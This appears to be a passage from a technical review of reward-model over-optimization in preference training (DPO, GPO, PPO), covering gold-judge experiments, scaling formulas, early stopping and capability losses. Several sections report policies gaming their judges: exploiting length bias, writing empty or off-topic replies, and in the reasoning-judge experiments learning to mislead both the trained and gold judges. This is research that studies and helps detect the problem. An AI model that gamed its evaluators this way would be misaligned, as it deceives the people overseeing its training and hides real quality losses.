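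Random label noise, overfitting and a poorly chosen goal can also produce a disappointing policy. The difference shows up on new prompts:

| Problem | Labeling judge's score on new prompts | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Rises more slowly | Rises more slowly |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| Over-optimization | Keeps rising | Stalls or falls |
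| Poorly chosen goal | Keeps rising | Rises by the chosen standard, which is the wrong one |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* why simple noise in a judge's scores can't lower quality. In the earlier model, a score is true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does, so a response that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. More noise makes this expected gain smaller but never negative, so choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality.

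They attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the judge learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model learns that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than almost any in that data, and at some point the extra length stops improving them.

Overfitting is easier to detect, because a policy that has only memorized good answers to its training prompts will score badly on new prompts, even when the labeling judge does the scoring.

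A goal can also be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly. For instance, Guo and colleagues' harmlessness evaluation could reward a policy for refusing every request. Experiments that treat one judge as the truth can't detect this kind of failure, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own experiments.

### The gold-judge experiment

Asking people to rate a policy at every checkpoint would cost too much. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the people with a gold judge, a model whose preferences count as correct by definition. The experiment has four steps:

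1. Have the gold judge label pairs of responses.
2. Train a weaker judge on those labels.
3. Train a policy to score well with the weaker judge.
4. Score the policy's responses with both judges as training goes on.

The policy never trains on the gold judge's scores. If the weaker judge's score rises while the gold judge's falls, the weaker judge must be wrong about the responses the policy now writes.

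Their gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the weaker judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. Each weaker judge in the main experiment learned from 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, either with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO or by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

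Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reproduced over-optimization with language models that simulated human annotators, but the range of suitable penalties for leaving the reference policy differed between simulated and human feedback. An experiment with a gold judge can therefore show that quality rises and then falls, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop a run that uses human labels.

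### The scaling formula and its peak

To compare runs, researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its reference. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\Delta_\pi(y)\big], \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

It is zero before training. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

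$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_R$ come from fitting the curve to measurements, and $\beta_R$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the DPO loss. Quality improves faster as the policy moves if $\alpha$ is larger, and the judge's errors reduce that improvement sooner if $\beta_R$ is larger.

The curve's slope is $\alpha - \beta_R - \beta_R\log d$. Setting it to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks:

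$$d^* = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta_R} - 1\Big)$$

Substituting this back gives a peak gain of $\beta_R d^*$. With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_R = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = \exp(1.5)$, or about 4.48:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain $R(d)$ | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 5.0 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 8.96 | 80.3 | 1.10 | 61% |
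| 12.18 | 148.4 | 0 | 0% |

The shares in the last column don't depend on the constants, because the gain at $c$ times the best distance is $c(1-\log c)$ times its peak. Stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the peak gain, while going to twice the best distance loses 39%.

The peak's position depends heavily on the constants. If $\beta_R$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the best distance would be 10.3 instead of 4.5, and the KL divergence there would be about 106 instead of 20. A small error in the fit can therefore lead to a poor stopping point.

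The formula also suggests how much retraining the labeler, as D2PO does, could help. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, the gain increases by $\beta_R d\log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming the constants stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

### Over-optimization in offline DPO

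DPO has no separate reward model during training, so it isn't obvious that the formula applies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does for DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, on a fixed set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each method and size, they tried seven values of the DPO coefficient $\beta$ to produce policies at different distances from the reference.

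They measured quality by the win-rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. With all three methods, this win-rate rose and then fell as the distance grew. The formula fitted the win-rates about twice as closely as a quadratic function of the KL divergence did, but only about as well as a quadratic function of $d$. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular curve.

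Many of the policies that moved furthest were at their best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. They had not seen any pair twice by then, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain why they got worse. Larger models were less prone to over-optimization, as were models trained with IPO, the largest of which showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the loss doesn't constrain the policy enough. Consider a prompt with three possible responses, where the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 5% and puts the other 90% on C, a response that nobody has judged and that could be nonsense.

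Online DPO has some protection against this. If the policy starts to write C often, the judge will compare C with other responses in the next training pairs. The policy will then move away from C, unless the judge mistakenly prefers it. So the risk shifts from responses that no one has labeled to responses the judge labels wrongly. This fits Guo and colleagues' experiment with summaries, in which the offline policy's win-rate dropped while the online policy's kept rising.

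The constants from these offline runs can't predict the peak of an online run. GPT-4 also wasn't a gold judge in Gao and colleagues' sense, because people provided the training labels. Part of the measured decline could therefore reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human labelers. The general pattern probably does carry over, since an online policy also moves toward responses that its judge overrates. Lanchantin and colleagues' policies exploited a length bias in this way, and in D2PO's experiments a fixed reward model's accuracy on new responses sometimes fell to chance. The next section covers online DPO runs that collapsed under DeBERTa and Beaver reward models.

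### How far a judge's data can take a policy

A reward model's knowledge of human preferences is limited by the comparisons behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how that limits the policy. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the expected reward by more than

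$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit rises with the KL divergence until the comparisons run out of useful information. If $M$ is 100,000 and $p$ is 1%, that happens at a KL divergence of about 7.6. Moving the policy further can't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

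Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence only from 7.6 to 8.3, and doubling the useful KL divergence would take about 200 million comparisons.

In an experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold judge and labeled $M$ pairs, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select responses. The highest gold reward that this selection could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

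They then repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the originals. The same trend appeared, with a slightly looser fit. More comparisons still led to better responses, which supports the distinction between noise and over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, but their limit is still useful for understanding online DPO because it covers any way of using the comparisons. Suppose a reward model learns from 100,000 human comparisons, is then fixed, and labels a million new pairs during training. Those labels add no information about human preferences because they depend only on what the reward model already learned. In practice, a reward model also draws on knowledge from pretraining, which the theory leaves out, and an LLM judge may not have learned from any comparisons that could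 be counted.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges in training

A judge can agree closely with the gold judge on existing responses and still fail when used to train a policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers used its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning, while others gave a score directly. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

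The policies trained with GRPO, not DPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about online DPO.

The non-reasoning judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies trained with them eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge on held-out prompts. According to the gold judge, all of these policies ended up severely over-optimized. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in gold-judge scores and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the decline.

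The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge before policy training and what happened afterwards. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
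| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement doesn't predict the outcome here. The two judges with agreement scores of about 86 had opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement failed. Like PPE, the agreement test used only responses that existed before policy training.

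The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning by training versions of the 8B judge that wrote about 43, 200 or 980 tokens of reasoning per response. Policies trained against the judges with the shortest reasoning over-optimized most, and those trained against the judges with the longest reasoning reached the highest gold scores.

When the researchers read the responses of one Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had earned its high scores by misleading the judges. Those scores included 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. The judges in the last two rows may therefore not have solved the problem, although their results suggest they did.

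This result weakens the case for relying on a gold judge. The gold score rose because the gold judge was wrong, which made training look successful. The smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to mislead a smaller judge could also mislead the gold judge.

It is also an example of the problem from the previous section, where a policy's gains carry over to a judge it never trained with. GPT-4.1 used different prompts and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one by one, yet it made the same kind of mistake. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so a judge from another developer might not have made it. Someone reading a few dozen responses would have noticed the problem immediately.

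A smaller experiment comes closer to online DPO because its Qwen3-8B judges compared pairs of responses and recorded only which one won. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same prompt that it beat. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, but the policy trained with it still over-optimized severely.

The policy trained with the reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, again learned to mislead its evaluators. It scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. Discarding the size of score differences, as online DPO usually does, therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-optimization.

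### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines, but the labeling judge's scores don't show when that is. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model, using a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The average reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later checkpoints had lower AlpacaEval scores, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

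They therefore reported the checkpoint from step 150 instead of the one with the highest reward, which was a worse policy. The step-150 checkpoint had a length-controlled win-rate of 80.9%, up from 59.4% before training. Its responses were about a third shorter than the original model's, so longer answers can't explain the improvement.

This run also used reinforcement learning, but choosing a checkpoint works the same way in online DPO. The choice has to be based on new responses scored by a separate evaluator. In Rafailov and colleagues' offline experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was a useful guide to its win-rate.

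Qi and colleagues appear to have used the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint and to report its quality, which tends to make the result too high. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win-rate of 50%. If a developer tests each on a separate set of 500 prompts, the highest of the ten scores will be about 53.4% on average, by chance alone. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

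Early stopping also depends on an accurate evaluator. With the reasoning judges described above, the gold score was highest near the end of training, when the policy had learned to mislead the gold judge. A developer who stopped at the highest gold score would have chosen one of the worst policies. A few human comparisons at several checkpoints would give some protection against this.

### Adjusting checkpoint selection for length

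To counter the length bias that their policies exploited, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by the labeling judge's length-normalized scores on about 470 held-out prompts. They report that the method "generalizes well."

The chosen policies had much higher length-controlled win-rates than the starting model. But the main results don't compare this rule with choosing by raw reward or using the last checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much the correction helped. The correction also affects only which checkpoint a developer keeps, and every checkpoint is still trained on labels that favor longer responses.

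When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to offline DPO, the relation between distance and win-rate changed, but over-optimization remained and may have worsened.

### Stronger regularization

A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy closer to its reference. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. It changed how far a policy moved from the reference, but policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same distance. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

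In a similar test, the researchers in the reasoning-judge experiment trained a Llama policy with the 14B non-reasoning judge and four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy over-optimized with all four weights.

Raising $\beta$ in DPO has a comparable effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a larger $\beta$ stayed closer to the reference, and those that stayed close enough avoided the decline. This helps only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. With fixed labels, a larger $\beta$ only slows the policy's drift, so a long enough run may still pass the peak.

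IPO's better results suggest that, at least offline, a loss with a finite target can help more than a stronger penalty. In He, Zhao and colleagues' online experiments, IPO had no clear advantage over DPO.

### Ensembles of judges

A developer can also label each pair with several judges and combine their scores. This should help with errors peculiar to one judge, because the other judges' scores will usually outweigh them. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of this method. Coste and colleagues (2024) concluded that reward model ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization," and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

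Using several judges has limited benefit because judges tend to make the same errors. By Kohli's formula, with the correlation of 0.44 from RewardBench, five judges are worth about 1.8 independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise this above about 2.3. Judges may share more or fewer errors on a trained policy's responses.

The errors that judges share are also the most troublesome. A policy trained on the judges' average score gains little from exploiting one judge's error, but it still gains from exploiting errors that most of them share. Using only the lowest score is stricter, but as with pessimistic distillation, it helps only if at least one judge detects the flaw.

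## Win-rates set against tests of general capability

A policy can lose abilities without any change in its win-rate if few test prompts require them or the judge overlooks the loss. Testing the policy before and after training on benchmarks with known answers can reveal such losses. Oh and colleagues reported win-rate and benchmark accuracy for 54 combinations of prompts, judge, policy and method of choosing pairs. In some combinations, the judge preferred the trained policy almost every time even though the policy's accuracy on the benchmarks had fallen.

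### How the study worked

Oh and colleagues started from four pretrained models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 10,000 examples each from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. They fine-tuned each model for one pass on the preferred responses and used the resulting SFT model as both the reference policy and the baseline. Online DPO then ran for 625 steps using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 162 runs in all.

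The judges were the weak DeBERTa reward model, the much stronger Skywork model, Beaver-7B and three sizes of GPT-5. Beaver served as a safety judge and labeled only harmlessness prompts, although it probably scores helpfulness. GPT-5-mini labeled harmlessness prompts for the three smaller policies, and all three GPT-5 models labeled UltraFeedback prompts for Qwen2.5-7B.

The same judges that labeled the training pairs apparently also produced the win-rates. If so, the capability check is the only measurement in the study that doesn't depend on the labeling judge.

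The learning rate listed for training with the GPT-5 judges is one fifth of the rate for training with the reward models. Fewer failures with GPT-5 could therefore come from smaller updates as well as better labels.

### Multiple-choice accuracy as a capability check

The check used seven benchmarks. Oh and colleagues cite OpenBookQA, ARC, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and BoolQ, probably counting ARC's easy and challenge sets separately. These benchmarks mostly cover school science, common sense and short reading questions, and none tests mathematics, programming or conversation.

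The score is average accuracy under acc_norm, a scoring rule in the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who developed the software, explain the rule in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The software divides the log-probability the model assigns to each answer option by the option's length in bytes, then picks the option with the highest result.

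Suppose a model is asked which gas plants absorb, and it gives "neon" a log-probability of −8 and "carbon dioxide" −14. "Neon" has the higher log-probability, mainly because it is short. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length in bytes gives −2 for "neon" and −1 for "carbon dioxide", so the software picks "carbon dioxide".

In this test, the model ranks options and never writes a response. Biderman and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly measure whether a model can produce coherent and relevant text. A policy could therefore stop answering users and still keep its score.

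A model can score lower after training without having lost knowledge. If training changes how it responds to the prompt format, its accuracy can move by a few points. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on ARC's challenge set, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with one common format and 72.4% with another, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%.

Very large drops are harder to dismiss. Random guessing would average about 36% on these seven tests, so a model that started at 65% would lose about 29 points if it ended up doing no better than guessing.

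### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The study's main question was whether careful selection of training pairs beats random selection. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed selecting the data during training in order to get more out of a limited labeling budget. Oh and colleagues adapted the idea in two stages. They first kept the prompts on which the policy seemed most uncertain, estimated from $M$ sampled responses as

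$$\hat H(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

From those prompts, they kept the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the DPO loss.

The first stage may favor prompts with long responses because the formula sums log-probabilities over all tokens. If each token contributes −1, a 200-token response counts as four times as uncertain as a 50-token one.

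The second stage selects pairs on which the policy already has a strong implied preference. If that preference is three units, the weight on the DPO update is about 95% when the judge disagrees with the policy and 5% when it agrees, so each pair either corrects the policy strongly or barely changes it.

This selection gave a higher average win-rate than random selection in only 10 of the 27 comparisons. In six of those, one of the random runs had apparently collapsed, and in the other four the lead was two points or less. Random selection sometimes did much better. With GPT-5-mini labeling harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones.

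Selecting pairs was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from the current policy are already informative enough that choosing among them adds little. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a rule that seeks out varied pairs might do better.

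### Accuracy losses behind high win-rates

The results for DeBERTa depend heavily on the prompts. These are the averages with random pairs:

| Policy | Harmlessness: win-rate | Harmlessness: change in accuracy | Helpfulness: win-rate | Helpfulness: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | −11.54 | 96.1% | +2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | −5.33 | 89.0% | +0.80 |
| Gemma-2B | 78.9% | −12.35 | 92.9% | +1.29 |

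Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness is the clearest case of a high win-rate alongside a loss of general capability. It won nearly every comparison with its SFT model but lost more than five points of accuracy. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.5 points, so all three runs lost accuracy. With Skywork as the judge, the same policy gained 1.18 points on the same prompts, so harmlessness training doesn't always cause this loss.

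A high win-rate under a weak judge doesn't always mean that a policy has lost general capability. DeBERTa also labeled the helpfulness pairs, and all three policies trained on them gained accuracy, including Llama-3.2-3B, which had a 96.1% win-rate. DeBERTa may score an off-topic reply to a dangerous request as harmless but give a low score to an off-topic reply to a request for help. The study didn't test this explanation.

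Oh and colleagues write that policies trained with weaker judges often had win-rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points of accuracy, but their averages don't show this. Eight of the 54 combinations averaged a win-rate of at least 90%, and the largest average accuracy loss among them was 5.33 points, for Qwen3-1.7B. The nine combinations that lost more than nine points had average win-rates between 42.6% and 78.9%. Single runs could still fit the description, because each average covers three seeds, whose results can differ widely.

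### What an average over three seeds can hide

The published averages and standard deviations can be used to bound the lowest single run. Let three values have mean $m$ and sample standard deviation $s$. The lowest value is furthest from the mean when the other two are equal. The deviations are then $-2a$, $a$ and $a$, and their squares sum to $6a^2 = 2s^2$, so $a = s/\sqrt3$. The lowest value is therefore at most $2s/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15 standard deviations, below the mean. By a similar argument, it is at least 0.58 standard deviations below.

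On harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa had a mean win-rate of 73.7% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Because no win-rate can exceed 100%, one seed must have won about 29% of its comparisons and the other two between 92% and 100%. The mean change in accuracy was −11.54 points with a standard deviation of 16.03, which would fit one seed that lost about 30 points and two that lost about two.

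Nine combinations have this kind of spread in accuracy, with standard deviations between 14 and 19 points. In the other 45, the standard deviation is at most 4.7 points. The fourth column below gives an estimate of the worst seed's loss, assuming that the other two seeds changed by the same amount. The last column gives a lower limit on every seed's win-rate, regardless of which seed lost accuracy.

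| Prompts and judge | Policy and pair selection | Average change in accuracy | Estimated change for worst seed | Average win-rate | Lowest possible win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B, random | −9.55 | −28 | 54.9% | 32% |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B, random | −11.54 | −30 | 73.7% | 29% |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B, random | −12.35 | −29 | 78.9% | 42% |
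| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B, uncertainty | −9.42 | −31 | 43.9% | 5% |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B, random | −10.44 | −31 | 45.9% | 16% |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B, random | −9.44 | −28 | 42.6% | 17% |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B, uncertainty | −9.50 | −26 | 61.5% | 53% |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B, random | −9.63 | −29 | 53.0% | 49% |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B, uncertainty | −9.40 | −29 | 56.0% | 44% |

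The estimated losses are all close to the loss expected from a fall to random guessing. The most likely explanation is that in each of these nine combinations, one run collapsed and the other two changed much less.

The tables don't show whether the Llama seed with the 29% win-rate is also the one that lost 30 points, but it probably is. The five combinations, out of 54, whose win-rates varied most between seeds (standard deviations above 22 points) are all among these nine. That would be unlikely if low win-rates and lost accuracy affected different runs.

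If the inference is right, DeBERTa penalized the collapsed Llama policy, and no run combined a 73.7% win-rate with an 11.54-point loss. If it is wrong, one run won over 90% of its comparisons after losing about 30 points, as the paper's text suggests. The plot's caption gives win-rates above 70%, which fits the averages better. Oh and colleagues say they have released the model checkpoints, so testing each seed separately would show whether the inference is right.

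Skywork's results on UltraFeedback are more worrying, because Skywork is a far more accurate judge. The average win-rate did fall below 50% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B with random pairs, as it should if a run collapses. But with uncertainty selection, every Qwen3-1.7B run won at least 53% of its comparisons, even though one lost at least 18 points of accuracy, and probably about 26. With random pairs, all three Gemma-2B runs won between 49% and 57%, including one that lost at least 19 points of accuracy.

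There are two possible explanations for those runs. Skywork may have rated broken responses about as highly as the SFT model's, or the policy may have kept writing normal responses while the log-probabilities it assigned to the benchmark's answer options went wrong. The paper includes no responses from these runs, and reading a few would show which explanation is right.

Some accuracy losses with a strong judge were milder. Llama-3.2-3B trained with Skywork on helpfulness averaged a 92.5% win-rate and lost an average of 1.56 points of accuracy. The standard deviations imply that every seed won at least 89% of its comparisons and that at least one lost more than four points of accuracy.

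Oh and colleagues suggest that uncertainty selection might make fragile runs more stable. The harmlessness results appear to support this, since all three collapses happened with random pairs, but on UltraFeedback each method had three. Overall, 6 of 81 runs with random pairs collapsed, compared with 3 of 81 with selected pairs, and this difference is too small to rule out chance.

Three seeds are too few to measure how often training fails. If a recipe collapses in a third of its runs, there is about a 30% chance that none of three seeds will collapse, and about a 4% chance with eight seeds. Reporting every seed's result requires no extra runs and shows whether a low average comes from a single collapse or a moderate loss in every run.

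### Empty and irrelevant responses

One Gemma-2B run with Beaver ended with a policy that wrote nothing at all. Oh and colleagues tracked 16 sampled responses during training:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | over 70% |

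A judge that measures helpfulness should rank an empty response last. A judge of harmlessness might rate an empty response as safe, but a policy that never answers has no practical use. In this case the win-rate is clearly wrong as a measure of quality, even without a benchmark to compare it with.

The capability check may have missed this failure, but we can't be sure because the table doesn't give the run's seed or selection method. If the run used uncertainty selection, its accuracy barely changed, because the three Gemma-2B runs of that kind gained an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If it used random pairs, it could be the run that lost about 28 points. In either case, counting empty responses would have revealed the failure by step 200.

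Such counts take little extra work because developers already have the test responses they sent to the judge. Sixteen responses are enough to notice a total collapse but not a rare failure. If 3% of a policy's responses are empty, a sample of 16 will contain none about 61% of the time, while a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain several.

Average response length is also worth tracking, since a sudden change in either direction can signal a problem. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, responses to chat prompts grew longer, but solutions to mathematics problems sometimes became far too short. Early in training, the policy's shorter solutions were more often correct, and runs that became unstable took that pattern to an extreme when the researchers kept the reference policy fixed instead of updating it. Validation reward fell along with length in those runs, so in this case the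 score did reflect the failure.

Length checks won't catch a policy that writes fluent nonsense. When asked about naphthalene, a Llama-3.2-3B policy trained with DeBERTa responded with a remark about an election. When asked for help with an insult, it mentioned the time of day. Only one of the ten bad responses that Oh and colleagues print is empty. They don't say which run produced these responses. If it was the run with the 29% win-rate, the judge had marked most of its output as worse, so the examples show that the policy collapsed but not that the win-rate failed to reflect it.

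A relevance check could catch such responses. Another model could judge whether each response addresses its prompt, or the responses could be shuffled among the prompts and scored again. If a judge's scores hardly fall after shuffling, either the responses have little to do with their prompts or the judge gives little weight to the prompts. Refusals need to be counted separately, because declining a dangerous request can be the right response even though it provides none of the requested information.

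### Mathematics after chat training

Lanchantin and colleagues test for lost ability more cleanly, because they used different models to label and evaluate responses, and their benchmarks required the policy to write out solutions. Besides the chat and mathematics runs described earlier, they trained three policies on both kinds of prompt. They used the same reward model to label the chat responses and the same program to check the mathematical ones. The last two columns below use GPT-4o as the judge.

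| Training prompts | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

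Chat training nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win-rate and cut Math500 accuracy by 12.4 points. The policy still solved a third of the Math500 problems and scored very well with a judge it had never trained against, so it had not collapsed. Its losses were mostly in math, which was not a focus of chat training.

The order of training also mattered. The policy trained on mathematics first and chat second had the highest AlpacaEval win-rate in the table but the lowest scores on both mathematics tests.

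Training on chat and mathematics prompts together avoided the loss. The resulting policy scored almost as well on mathematics as the one trained on mathematics alone, and slightly better on AlpacaEval than the one trained on chat alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming prompts, so a policy that learns to answer those correctly also wins more comparisons.

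However, the mixed run also drew on 150,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the chat run, and could run for up to 15,000 steps instead of 1,500. The researchers chose its checkpoint by the average of the chat and mathematics scores, which would exclude a checkpoint that had become bad at mathematics. The result shows that a policy can improve at chat without getting worse at mathematics, but not how much mixing the prompts helped preserve its mathematics performance.

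### Does a benchmark drop refute a preference gain?

A lower benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a preference gain is false, because the two can be measured on different prompts. Suppose 5% of users' prompts are mathematical. If a policy wins 65% of its comparisons on the other prompts but only 30% on the mathematical ones, its overall win-rate is about 63%. People could really prefer its responses overall even though it has become much worse at mathematics. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developer wants the model for.

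A higher win-rate can also come with only a small loss in general capability. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares offline DPO with a new method on Llama3-8B. It reports that DPO had the higher peak win-rate on AlpacaEval 2, 64.5% to 63.4%, but that its average benchmark performance was about 1.5% lower. The paper also lists the win-rate at the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy and the accuracy at the checkpoint with the best win-rate, so readers can see how much of one measure a developer loses by choosing a checkpoint for the other.

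Some apparent losses come from the scoring. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks involving companies' financial filings, using offline DPO with an extra term that keeps the preferred responses likely. Midway through training, measured accuracy at extracting details from a filing fell to 61.6%, mostly because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the scoring accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. The Math500 loss could include similar cases, because the scoring program looks for a final answer in a set form, and Lanchantin and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from answers the program couldn't read.

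The model did get worse at another of Yuan's tasks, which was to sort questions into five categories by writing one of five fixed labels. Average accuracy over eight seeds fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, with individual seeds ending between 48.8% and 76.9%. Some responses contained invented labels, but by the end most errors were valid labels for the wrong category, so no change in scoring would fix them.

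On Yuan's three tasks, the final losses were 0.55, 3.52 and 30.16 points. Their average is 11.4, close to several of the averages in Oh and colleagues' study, but no single task lost close to 11 points. An average over seven benchmarks can hide a severe loss on one of them, just as an average over seeds can hide one collapsed run. The extraction and sorting tasks were both absent from the preference pairs, but only the sorting task lost much accuracy, so a task's absence from the training data didn't predict whether it would have a large loss.

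These experiments also show why multiple-choice scores based on log-probabilities can mislead. The log-probability of correct answers fell by 1.04 per token on a task that required structured commands and by 1.47 on the sorting task. Those declines are fairly similar, but the accuracy of the model's written answers fell by 3.52 points on one task and 30.16 on the other.

Yuan decided in advance to count an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within five points of zero. Failing to find a significant drop would not have been enough, since a small, noisy experiment will often miss a real one. Of the three tasks, only extraction met this standard.

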